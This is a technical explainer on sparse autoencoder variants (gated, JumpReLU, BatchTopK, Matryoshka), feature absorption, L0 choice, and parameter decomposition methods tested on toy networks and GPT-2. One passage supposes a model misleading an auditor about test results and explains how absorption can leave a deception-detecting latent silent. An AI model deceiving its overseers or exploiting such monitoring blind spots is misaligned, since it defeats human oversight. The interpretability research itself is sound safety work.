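Gated and Matryoshka dictionaries correct known faults of the standard sparse autoencoder, but the published versions of both still train on the squared error between the activation and its copy. A gated dictionary changes how training imposes sparsity, and a Matryoshka dictionary changes how the latents are organised. Neither change depends on what the loss compares, so a developer can add a KL term to either design. A Matryoshka dictionary makes several copies of each activation, and the KL term requires a separate run through the model's later layers for each copy it covers, so applying the term only to the final copy would take the least compute.

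### Shrinkage with a single latent

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to remove shrinkage, the tendency of the sparsity penalty to make latents fire too weakly. Suppose a dictionary has one latent, the value to copy is 2, and λ is 1. If the latent fires with strength x, the loss is

(2 − x)² + x

The slope of this curve is −2(2 − x) + 1, which is zero at x = 1.5. The loss there is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 2 for a perfect copy. For any target t above 0.5, the best strength is t − 0.5, and for smaller targets it is zero. The penalty therefore switches off weak latents, as intended, but it also subtracts 0.5 from every latent that stays on, which doesn't make the dictionary any sparser.

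Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to correct shrinkage by scaling the strengths back up after training. They froze the directions of a standard dictionary for a one-layer language model and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the gated design's improvement. The penalty had apparently also led training to worse directions, which rescaling can't fix.

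To measure shrinkage, they divide the average of ‖ĥ‖² by the average of ĥ · h. In the one-latent example this gives 1.5² / (1.5 × 2) = 0.75, and a value of 1 means no shrinkage. Comparing the lengths of ĥ and h is less reliable, because a copy that leaves something out is also shorter than the original. If h is (2, 0.3) and the copy is (2, 0), the ratio is 1, even though the copy is shorter than h.

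### The gate and the magnitude

In a standard dictionary, one number determines both whether a latent fires and how strongly. The gated encoder computes two:

π = G(h − b) + c

m = ReLU(M(h − b) + d)

z = m where π is positive, and 0 elsewhere

The gate score π turns the latent on or off, and the magnitude m sets its strength. The decoder is unchanged. Each row of M is the corresponding row of G multiplied by a learned positive factor, so the two paths use the same direction and the design adds only two numbers per latent. Letting the two paths learn separate directions made the results slightly worse.

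The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate. But the jump from off to on has no useful gradient, so the penalty uses the positive part of the gate score. By itself this would push every gate shut, because nothing in the reconstruction term could push back through the jump. The loss therefore has a third, auxiliary term, which treats the gate scores as if they were strengths and requires them to reconstruct the activation too:

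loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(ReLU(π₁) + ReLU(π₂) + …) + ‖h − ĥ_gate‖²

Here ĥ_gate is the copy that a frozen version of the decoder makes from ReLU(π). Freezing this version keeps the penalised scores from influencing the latents' directions, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues got worse results when they didn't freeze it.

With the same single latent, the last two terms of the loss are (2 − π)² + π, so the gate score π still settles at 1.5. The magnitude has no penalty, so it reaches 2. Only the magnitude enters the copy, so the penalty on the gate score doesn't shrink the copy.

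These are the results for three dictionaries trained on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, an open Google model:

| Dictionary | L0 | Loss recovered | Rise in cross-entropy | Shrinkage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.8 | 97.15% | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gated | 28.0 | 98.53% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Gated | 12.3 | 97.14% | 0.49 | 1.00 |

"Loss recovered" is the scale on which GPT-4's dictionary scored 98.2 percent. Replacing the activation with zeros raises this model's cross-entropy from 2.54 to 19.59, so a gain of 1.4 percentage points nearly halves the loss that the dictionary adds. The gated design can also match the standard one's added loss with fewer than half as many active latents. A gated training step takes up to 50 percent more compute, so the standard dictionaries had 50 percent more latents to keep the comparison reasonably fair.

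The gated design also did better at every site tested in Pythia-2.8B, and at all but one of the MLP and residual stream sites in Gemma-7B. But at layer 27 of Gemma-7B, near the end of the model, a gated dictionary with 26 active latents raised cross-entropy by 1.46. The standard dictionary raised it by 5.25, and fewer than 2 percent of its latents ever fired, so its training had largely failed.

The evidence that gated latents are easier to understand is weaker. Human raters judged 342 latents, mostly without knowing where each came from, and scored them 0 for uninterpretable, 1 for maybe and 2 for interpretable. Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

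### JumpReLU and TopK

Because the gate and the magnitude use the same direction, a trained gated encoder is equivalent to a single score with a threshold. The latent outputs zero below the threshold and the full score above it, which is the JumpReLU function. An ordinary ReLU can also have a threshold, but it subtracts the threshold from every score that passes. Suppose a latent's score varies around 0 when its feature is absent and around 2 when it is present. A ReLU with a threshold of 1 keeps out most of the noise, but it turns scores of 2 and 2.5 into 1 and 1.5. Doubling the outputs corrects the first score but turns the second into 3. JumpReLU leaves the scores at 2 and 2.5.

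Later designs get the same benefit more simply. A JumpReLU dictionary learns the threshold directly, using an approximate gradient close to the jump, and needs no second reconstruction. In Anthropic's version, the penalty levels off as a latent gets stronger, so it barely shrinks latents that are clearly on. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, limits the number of active latents across a whole batch instead of at each token position. With 2,048 activations and k = 40, it keeps the 81,920 strongest latents in the batch, so a complicated token can use more than a simple one. After training, one threshold for all latents replaces the ranking. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, treat JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the state of the art, and there is little reason to start a new project with the original gated form.

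### Splitting and absorption

These designs all reconstruct activations more accurately with a given number of active latents, but a latent still may not mean what it seems to mean. One complication is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary has several narrow latents in place of a general one, as with "by" in GPT-2 small. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Splitting is often harmless, because an analyst can find the narrow latents and consider them together.

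Feature absorption is a worse problem, in which a general latent remains but stops firing on particular cases that a more specific latent now covers. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction s and the word "short" along a direction w, where s and w are orthogonal unit vectors. If we ignore everything else about the words, the activation is s on "sun" and s + w on "short".

A dictionary that separates the concepts has one latent for s and one for w. On "short" both fire with strength 1, for a total of 2. If the "short" latent instead writes along the diagonal between s and w, it can reproduce s + w alone with a strength of 1.41. The "starts with S" latent can then stay inactive on "short" if its encoder reads s − w, which is 1 on "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly, but the second has a smaller sparsity penalty and fewer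 active latents. Chanin and colleagues prove in a similar setting that this penalty keeps falling as absorption increases.

Their main example comes from a published dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe on the activation detects its first letter. A latent for "short" fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction to the activation. Zeroing this latent hurt the model's spelling of "short" far more than zeroing any other. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent, zeroing it had little effect, so the model was using that component to spell the word.

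They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in dictionaries that were wider or had fewer active latents. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts a word only if every latent for the first letter is inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. It misses cases where several latents together absorb the feature, and cases where absorption is only partial. In a toy model where the general feature varied in strength, the latent for that feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when the specific feature was also present, and did not fire at all if the general feature was somewhat weaker than usual.

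### What a silent latent can mean

Suppose an analyst finds a latent that fires on many examples of deception, then runs the model on thousands of new conversations, and the latent never fires. If a narrower latent, such as one for misleading an auditor about test results, has absorbed the general concept, the general latent would be expected not to fire during that kind of deception. It would still look convincing, because analysts usually judge a latent by the examples on which it fires most strongly, and absorption doesn't affect those.

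With absorption, the information is still in the dictionary, but under a different latent from the one the analyst is watching, whereas content in the reconstruction error is missing from the dictionary. In the "short" example the reconstruction error is zero, so the model's output doesn't change. A KL loss therefore can't detect the problem, and adding one to the training doesn't remove the incentive to absorb.

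When labelled examples exist, the analyst can use a linear probe to look for inputs where the probe detects the concept but the latent for it does not fire. Removing the latents that do fire, one at a time, can then show which of them represents the concept. For a hidden goal there may be no labelled examples. In that case, a general latent's failure to fire is weak evidence that the goal is absent, unless the dictionary's design makes absorption unlikely.

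### The Matryoshka loss

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to make it unlikely by requiring the early part of the dictionary to work without the rest. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points. In their main experiments these were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, the last being the whole dictionary. For each cut-off n, the decoder makes a copy ĥₙ from the first n latents only, and the loss adds up all the errors:

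loss = ‖h − ĥ₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖h − ĥ₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ₆₅₅₃₆‖²

The loss also includes a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing. BatchTopK selects the active latents once, over the whole dictionary, so a latent has the same strength in every reconstruction that includes it.

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes much later. On "short", the activation is s + w. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire, the first copy is zero and has a squared error of 2. If it fires, the first copy is s and the error falls to 1. The full dictionary copies the activation perfectly either way, so the standard loss has no error term that favours firing. The nested loss favours firing because it includes the difference in error at every cut-off before the "short" latent.

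The tests used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With 40 active latents, the absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05 for the Matryoshka dictionary and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. The Matryoshka dictionary needed one latent per letter on average, and the BatchTopK dictionary needed three. The Matryoshka dictionary explained 70 percent of the variance of the activations, compared with 72 percent for BatchTopK, and took about 50 percent longer to train. With more active latents, the two designs raised the model's cross-entropy by similar amounts.

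Matryoshka latents also predicted labels better than BatchTopK latents at every sparsity level across 35 classification tasks, on subjects such as professions, sentiment and programming languages. They beat all six alternative designs, including gated dictionaries, at removing one concept without disturbing others. Growing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved or maintained most of their scores, while the other designs often got worse. But in a model trained only on chess, where the board gives a known set of features to look for, the Matryoshka dictionary was no better than the others and did slightly worse at high L0.

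In a smaller experiment on a four-layer model trained on children's stories, a 300-latent dictionary had a latent for female words, including names. In a 1,000-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had a latent of its own. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female names that still fired on "Lily".

In a shorter training run, giving more weight to the full copy recovered the lost cross-entropy but made absorption worse. Finetuning a Matryoshka dictionary on the model's output with a loss on the full copy alone restores the incentive to absorb, so it would be safer to keep the nested terms.

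### Too few active latents

Bussmann and colleagues accept slightly worse reconstruction in return for better latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that when L0 is too low, better reconstruction can be a sign of worse latents. If more features are present than the dictionary can use, it can lower its error by blending features that tend to occur together. Researchers usually treat L0 as a matter of preference and compare designs by plotting reconstruction error against it, and this comparison can therefore favor a design with worse latents.

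Their simplest example has two features at right angles. In 40 percent of activations the first appears alone, in 40 percent both appear, and in the rest neither does. Only one latent may fire at a time. If each latent matches one feature, the dictionary misses one feature when both are present and is otherwise perfect, so the average error is 0.4. If the first latent instead mixes the two features in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4, the error rises from 0 to 0.308 when the first feature is alone but falls from 1 to 0.077 when both are present. The average error drops to 0.154, although the latent no longer matches either feature.

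The example holds the second latent fixed. If that latent can change too, the best solution has one latent for the first feature alone and another for the pair, with no error, which is absorption again. In this case, both problems arise because a limit on active latents rewards combining features that occur together.

A larger toy model had 50 features at right angles in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 present at a time. Because the researchers knew the features, they could build the correct dictionary by hand and compare it with trained ones. Training found the correct dictionary at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0, so the wrong dictionary would look better on a reconstruction plot. Every latent in the dictionary trained at an L0 of 5 was contaminated,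 whereas many were still right at an L0 of 18.

In a toy model with five features, of which two were present on average, reducing L0 from 2 to 1.8 was enough to pull a dictionary away from the correct solution, even when training started there. Latents picked up a positive amount of features that occurred with their own and a negative amount of features that avoided it. The paper also includes a proof that the correct dictionary is unstable whenever some inputs have more features than the dictionary may use. The proof is for a simplified dictionary without offsets, and its formula predicts positive mixing even between unrelated features, which the trained dictionaries didn't show.

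Nobody knows the correct features of a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a proxy, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents. This should rise when many latents contain a bit of the same feature, because their directions overlap. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify text, worked best at an L0 of around 200. Most published dictionaries they looked at had an L0 below 100.

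An appendix to the gated paper contains some independent support. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the encoders of trained dictionaries with a stronger search procedure and varied the number of latents it could use. Even when the procedure could use only 10 latents, directions from a dictionary trained with about 100 active latents reconstructed the model's behaviour better than directions from one trained with 10. Training with too few active latents seems to have damaged the directions themselves.

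The figure of 200 is much less certain than the general point. On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues had earlier found that first-letter latents were cleanest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the early layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, though they warned against treating this as an optimum. The best value may differ between concepts. It also depends on the dictionary's size, since a toy dictionary with room for only half of the features worked best at a lower L0. The proxy was nearly flat over a wide range at one layer of Gemma, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. The argument also assumes that features are directions and that a definite number of them are present at a time, which may not hold in a language model.

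If the correct L0 is uncertain, it is better to start high. In the toy model, lowering L0 to the correct value during training still produced the correct latents, but raising it from a value that was too low left many latents wrong. JumpReLU may be the safer choice because it can set a different threshold for each latent. In Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU lost much less probing performance than BatchTopK when L0 was too high.

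### The error that remains

The L0 argument changes how much weight the gated results deserve. Most of the evidence for the gated design is that it reconstructs better, or damages the output less, at a fixed and usually low L0. The improvement in the output is real, but it doesn't establish that the latents are closer to the model's own features. The design clearly corrects shrinkage, but a better estimate of each latent's strength does not prevent absorption, and directions that the dictionary drops stay in the reconstruction error.

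A Matryoshka dictionary fixes much of the absorption and splitting, but its reconstruction error is slightly larger. With 40 active latents, the reconstruction still missed 30 percent of the variance in Gemma's activations. The fix is also uneven, because the nested loss protects a general latent from being absorbed by a specific one only if a cut-off falls between them. In the main experiments, more than half of the latents came after the fourth cut-off and appeared only in the full reconstruction, so nothing in the loss discouraged them from absorbing one another. Rare concepts, such as a hidden goal, are likely to end up among these latents. The first-letter test provides little evidence about them, because first letters are common and general.

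*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss also doesn't guarantee that useful latents recur across training runs or sparsity levels. An analyst who treats an inactive latent as evidence of absence should therefore train several Matryoshka dictionaries, with different seeds and L0 values, and check that the latent behaves the same way in all of them.

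## Splitting the weights into parts

Dictionaries describe activations, which are the results of a network's computation, while the weights carry out that computation. Lee Sharkey, who worked on both methods below, told Filan in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that this difference is a reason to decompose the weights instead.

If a layer only rotates its input, a transcoder can imitate the rotation with a thousand latents, or with a million narrower ones that are each active less often. The transcoder's losses keep improving as it grows, although the layer still does only one thing. Extra parts bring no such improvement if they have to add up to the layer's own matrix. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also gives a practical reason to split the weights instead. A transcoder computes with a different formula from the layer it replaces, so it is hard to turn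 a finding about its latents into an edit of the weights. For the same reason, it is hard to predict what the network will do on unfamiliar text, which someone worried about a hidden goal needs to know.

Parameter decomposition treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and writes it as a sum of other vectors. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Their example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. They contend that a single vector in the space of weights implements this fact, even if the fact involves many neurons in several layers. Subtracting that vector from the weights should change the output only on text that uses the fact.

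### Three aims

The vectors in the sum are called components, and a good set of them should meet three conditions:

- They add up to the original weights (parameter faithfulness).
- The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
- Each is simple, meaning that it involves few matrices and has low rank in each.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can span. The output of a rank-one matrix depends on only one direction of its input and always lies along one direction, so a rank-one matrix is about as simple as a matrix can be.

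Dropping any of these conditions would allow a useless decomposition. The whole network, taken as a single component, adds up to itself and is the only component any input needs, but it isn't simple. The individual weights are simple and add up to the network, but most inputs need many of them. A collection of small networks, each trained from scratch for one task, could be simple and sparsely used, but wouldn't add up to the original weights. The sum matters because two networks with different weights can behave identically, so matching the output doesn't show that a decomposition describes this network.

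Braun and colleagues derive the second and third aims from description length, the number of bits needed to say which components an input uses and how. Suppose there are 1,024 components and each strength takes 8 bits. Naming a component takes 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so each rank-one component an input uses takes 18 bits, and two take 36. If the two merge into one rank-two component, they take 10 + 16 = 26 bits, because they share a name. But an input that needs only one of them then also takes 26 bits instead of 18. Merging therefore saves bits on average if more than 44 percent of the inputs that use either one use both. The 8 bits are a choice, and with a larger number fewer mergers would save bits, so even this criterion doesn't determine a single correct way to divide the weights.

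### The attribution-based method

Braun and colleagues called their first method attribution-based parameter decomposition. Write θ for the original weights, P₁ to P_C for the components, and f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x. Each training step has four passes:

1. Run the original network on x and record its output.
2. Work backwards from each output to find how it would respond to a small change in each weight. Use these slopes to estimate how much each component matters on x.
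3. Keep the k components with the highest estimates, add them together, and run the network with only those weights.
4. Work backwards from the difference between the two outputs, and update the components.

The estimate in the second step is the attribution:

A_c(x) = √( average over outputs o of (slope of f_o with respect to θ, times P_c)² )

Here "times" means multiplying each weight's slope by the component's value for that weight, then adding the products. The result approximates how much the outputs would change if the component were removed.

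The loss has three terms:

sum loss = ‖θ − (P₁ + … + P_C)‖²

output loss = D( f(x; θ), f(x; sum of the k chosen components) )

simplicity loss = for the chosen components, the sum of (singular value)ᵖ over all their matrices

D is a measure of distance between outputs, such as squared error or KL divergence. The singular values of a matrix are the strengths of the rank-one pieces that add up to it, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Rank has no useful gradient, for the same reason that L0 has none, so the method penalises the sum of the singular values, each raised to a power p of at most 1. With p = 0.5, a matrix with one singular value of 2 has a penalty of 1.41, and a matrix with two singular values of 1 has a penalty of 2. The penalty therefore pushes training toward lower rank. Two constants weight the second and third losses against the first.

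The method doesn't split the biases (the constant offsets) and treats them as one extra component that is always on. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the components so that a run with the chosen ones matched some of the original network's hidden activations, to guard against the problem with KL-only dictionaries.

They tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. The first was the toy model from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which squeezes a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recovers it:

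x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

With five features and two dimensions, W has two rows and five columns. Only the column for an active feature affects the hidden activation, so the natural mechanisms are the five columns. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, could find at most two parts, because W has rank two. The attribution-based method found all five. The parts it found pointed in nearly the same directions as the true columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were only 0.89 times as long. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the cosine similarity was 0.996 and the length ratio was 0.94.

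The second network computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so each neuron has to be used for several inputs. The method still found a component for each input. When Braun and colleagues removed half of the components at random, the output barely changed if the component for the active input remained, but changed a great deal if it was removed. Some components also did part of the computation for a second input, and this happened more often in a third network, which spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

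### Why it did not scale

Each component is as large as the whole network. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, so 10,000 components would take 1.24 trillion numbers. Computing the attributions also takes a backward pass for every output, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 outputs, one for each possible next token. Braun and colleagues suggest ways to reduce both the storage and the computation, and point out that using a dictionary for every layer also takes considerable computing resources. Still, the method as published is practical only for toy models.

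The choice of k was just as serious a problem. In the 100-input network, each input is active one percent of the time, so on average one is active and the obvious choice is k = 1. With that setting, some components learned to do the whole job for two different inputs, because some batches had more active inputs than the method could use components. Braun and colleagues mostly used k = 1.28 instead, averaged over batches of 256, but the method then used the spare components to split the work for one input. A badly chosen L0 causes the same faults in dictionaries. Here they appeared in a network where the right answer was known, whereas nobody knows how many mechanisms a language model uses per token. In a further test, on a hand-built network that computes four trigonometric functions, small changes to the settings greatly changed the result. The published result was the best of many runs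 and still had errors.

Attributions can also be badly wrong, because a slope describes only small changes. Suppose a component adds 10 to a score that is otherwise zero, and a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) turns the score into a probability of 0.99995. The curve is almost flat there, with a slope of about 0.000045, so the attribution, which is the slope times 10, is about 0.00045. Removing the component would lower the probability to 0.5, a change more than a thousand times as large. Attention uses a function that flattens in the same way. When attributions are wrong, the method selects the wrong components and then trains them to do the work of other components.

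### The stochastic method

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced all three of the troublesome pieces. They split each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

A subcomponent reads from direction V and writes to direction U. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, each subcomponent consists of 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix. Every subcomponent is already as simple as possible, so the method no longer needs a simplicity loss. However, a mechanism of higher rank, or one that spans several matrices, is split into pieces that someone has to group afterwards.

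The method learns a causal importance, g, for each subcomponent on each input, instead of using attributions and a fixed k. The value of g ranges from 0, for a subcomponent that can be removed entirely, to 1, for one that has to stay. A value of 0.95 means that scaling the subcomponent down by up to five percent should leave the output unchanged. Each subcomponent has its own tiny network, which predicts g from a single number, the amount of the direction V in the current activation.

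To test the predictions, training draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

The multiplier m, called the ablation mask, is drawn uniformly from between the subcomponent's importance g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, and one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. The network then runs with the masked weights, and its output should match the original network's.

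The full loss is

loss = sum loss + β₁ × output loss + β₂ × layerwise output loss + β₃ × importance loss

The sum loss is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The output loss compares the original network's output with its output when random masks apply to every matrix at once. That signal is noisy, so the layerwise version masks one matrix at a time, still measuring the difference at the network's final output. The importance loss is the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents. Without it, training could set every importance to 1 and never remove anything.

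The importance loss penalises g and not the size of the weights, so unlike the penalty in a dictionary, it doesn't push the subcomponents to shrink. It also discourages splitting a needed subcomponent in two, because the network would need both halves, each with an importance of about 1, and the loss would go up. In a dictionary, splitting a latent into two weaker ones can lower some sparsity penalties.

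Bushnaq and colleagues accept that their "causal importance" differs from the usual definition of causal dependence, under which an output depends on a part only if it would change without that part. Suppose that either of two subcomponents can produce the answer alone. Removing one changes nothing, so neither would appear important in a test that removes parts one at a time. Random masks sometimes weaken both at once, which makes the output worse, so at least one must have high importance. This is an advantage in a search, because one-at-a-time tests would miss a mechanism that has a backup.

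### A small matrix by hand

Take three features and store them in two dimensions, along the directions 120 degrees apart from the earlier examples. The matrix is

W = [ 1, −0.5, −0.5 ]
    [ 0, 0.87, −0.87 ]

and one feature is active at a time, with a value of 1. Here are two ways to write W as a sum of rank-one matrices.

The first uses the two rows as subcomponents. Subcomponent A reads (1, −0.5, −0.5) and writes to the first dimension, and subcomponent B reads (0, 0.87, −0.87) and writes to the second. For the first feature, B reads zero, so the network needs only A. It needs both for either of the other features, so the average is (1 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 1.67 subcomponents per input.

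The second way uses the three columns. Each subcomponent reads one feature and writes that feature's direction. Every input needs exactly one subcomponent, because the other two read zero. This split has more parts than the rank of W, but a smaller importance loss, so training favors it.

Suppose the second feature is active and, for the row split, the importance functions wrongly give A an importance of 0. If the random draw is r = 0.3, A's mask is 0.3 and the hidden activation becomes (−0.15, 0.87) instead of (−0.5, 0.87). If later layers use the first number, the output loss rises, and gradient descent raises A's importance. With the column split, the importances are 0, 1 and 0, and any draw gives the correct (−0.5, 0.87).

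### Parts that cancel

The random draws matter most when parts cancel. Suppose a network has a single weight of 1, so its output equals its input, and that weight is split into three parts, 1, +2 and −2. The +2 and −2 are spurious because nothing in the network corresponds to them.

Suppose the first part has an importance of 1 and the spurious parts have an importance of 0. On an input of 1, the output is 1 both when all three parts are present and when both spurious parts are removed, so a method that checks only these two cases detects no error. But removing only the +2 gives an output of 1 − 2 = −1, and removing only the −2 gives 1 + 2 = 3.

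With random masks r₁ and r₂ on the spurious parts, the output is

1 + 2r₁ − 2r₂

If the draws are 0.9 and 0.4, the output is 2, and the squared error is 1. Averaged over all draws, the squared error is 4 × 1/6, or about 0.67. Training can remove this error by raising both importances to 1, but that increases the importance loss. It can also shrink the two parts towards zero together, which leaves their sum unchanged and adds no loss. For a pair of size s, the average error is s²/6, which falls steadily as s falls, so gradient descent can reach the right answer.

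Braun and colleagues had already described a larger version of the same problem. Any collection of specialist networks, even ones unrelated to the original's mechanisms, can be made to sum exactly to the original weights by adding a filler component equal to the original weights minus all the specialists. On every input, a single specialist then gives the right output. They concluded that idle components should be removable in any combination and by any amount. Their method didn't test this directly but used attributions to approximate the test. In the one-weight example, attributions would reveal the problem because the spurious parts have the largest ones, but they might not if the weight's output passed through a function with flat regions, such as a sigmoid.

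Random masks still cover only a few of the possible combinations and may almost never include the most harmful one, so later work searches for it deliberately.

### Results on networks with known mechanisms

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the earlier toy experiments and added harder ones. In one, they tested the argument about the rotating layer by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of the superposition model. With five features in two dimensions, a method that tracks features might split the identity matrix into five parts, even though the matrix only passes on two numbers. The correct decomposition has five subcomponents for W and two for the identity matrix.

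The stochastic method started with 20 subcomponents per matrix and found those seven, while the rest shrank to almost nothing. The attribution-based method failed on this model. The table shows the length of the recovered columns of W relative to the true ones, where 1 is perfect:

| Features and dimensions | Attribution-based | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 2 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 in 10 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
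| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | failed | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | failed | 1.031 |

The directions matched to three decimal places in all four stochastic runs.

The results for the network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons are harder to assess. The matrix that feeds the neurons split into 100 subcomponents, one per input, and each used the same neurons as the original to nearly the same degree. But the run started with 100 subcomponents for that matrix, so the count is weak evidence that the split is correct. The versions with two and three layers started with 400 and 500, and the extra ones dropped out. The matrix that carries the neurons' outputs back out split into 50 subcomponents that were all active together, so they amount to one block of rank 50. The attribution-based method had split the same matrix into about 100 parts.

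Bushnaq and colleagues think the single block is correct and blame the earlier result on a bad choice of k. They may well be right, since the new decomposition is cleaner and has less shrinkage. But they also write that they were unsure beforehand what the mechanisms in the output matrix were. The experiment on that matrix was therefore more a comparison of two methods that disagreed than a test against a known answer, and they decided in favour of the newer method.

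The constant β₃ still matters, although less than k did. When it was too low, one input switched on many subcomponents. When it was too high, the output matrix split into roughly one piece per input, and importances that should have been 1 fell well below 1. In the deeper networks, the results also varied with the random seed. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents were slightly too strong, for reasons the authors don't understand.

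They suggest some checks for networks whose mechanisms nobody knows. The unmasked sum of all subcomponents should perform as well as the original network. On most inputs at least some importances should reach 1, and if none do, β₃ is probably too high. The remaining output error should be no larger than the interference expected from superposition. The most useful suggestion is to plant a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix inserted into a language model, and see whether the method recovers it as one block. Unlike the toy results, this tests the method on the network of interest.

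### Induction and GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith applied the stochastic method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025). The original importance functions use one position at a time, so they can't account for how a word's importance depends on other words. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" matters more for what follows, but a function given only the word would assign both the same importance. Christensen and Smith gave the importance function its own small attention layer so that it could use information from other positions.

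The first target was a tiny transformer with two layers, one attention head in each, and no MLPs. A special token appears somewhere in a sequence of 64 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed it the first time. This is induction, which means continuing a pattern seen earlier in the text. In the first layer, attention marks the token after the special one with information about what came before it. In the second, attention copies the marked token to the final position as the prediction.

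In an attention layer, the query and key matrices determine which earlier positions to copy from, and the value matrix determines what to copy. In the first layer, the decomposition used one subcomponent in each of these matrices. In the second, it used one each in the query and key matrices and 11 in the value matrix, with about five of the 11 active at a time. The second layer's value matrix plausibly needs more than one because it has to carry the identity of any of 128 possible tokens. The subcomponents were active almost entirely at the positions the two-step account predicts.

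The decomposed model's output was within about 0.0001 nats of the original's. The attention pattern in the second layer also matched closely, with a KL divergence of 0.002, but the divergence in the first layer was 0.385. The training loss covered only the prediction at the last position, so the mismatch may be limited to first-layer attention that this prediction doesn't use. Even so, a near-perfect output and a recognisable circuit don't guarantee that every internal step matches the original.

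The second target was GPT-2 small, on only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little text, most of the subcomponents are idle on both sentences, so training can write a new mechanism into them, for instance a few subcomponents in the last layer that produce "golf" directly. This mechanism is sparser than the real computation but unrelated to it. Christensen and Smith countered this with losses that replace only a random subset of the layers and leave the others in their original form, so that a shortcut can't depend on the rest of the decomposed model being there.

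The two sentences needed 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP, two were active only on "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". Christensen and Smith then edited the original weights to remove the part that reads and writes along these subcomponents' directions. The probability of the right sport dropped sharply for the targeted athlete, while 100 unrelated facts were largely unaffected. For Bryant, the largest drop came from editing both the first name and the surname. The edits did not work in reverse, from sport to athlete. When asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the model still output "Tiger Woods".

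The edit is the most convincing part because it changes the real model rather than the decomposed copy. It shows that the association between athlete and sport passes through these directions in the first MLP. It is less clear whether the model stores the fact there, since damaging its recognition of the name might have a similar effect. The correct answer to the reversed question is some evidence against this alternative explanation.

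The count of 96 leaves out some of what the model does, because a head whose query or key matrix has no active subcomponents still attends uniformly. The GPT-2 experiment also used a simpler importance function without the attention layer, and 768 subcomponents per matrix, which is no more than the smaller dimension of any matrix in the model. It therefore provides little evidence about whether the method can separate mechanisms in superposition. A decomposition trained on two sentences can't support a claim about anything else in the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds that none of the work with the stochastic method had measured the output under the most damaging ablations.

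### When the sum gives a trivial answer

In the comments on the online announcement of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a reader argued that the sum constraint leaves the method nothing interesting to find, because a single matrix is a linear map. By this argument, if a matrix handles no more features than its larger dimension, the method can easily find one subcomponent per feature. If it handles more, as in superposition, the method can only return the whole map. The network with 50 neurons seemed to support this. Its input matrix reads 100 features from a space of 1,000 dimensions, which has plenty of room for them, and the method returned its output matrix as one block.

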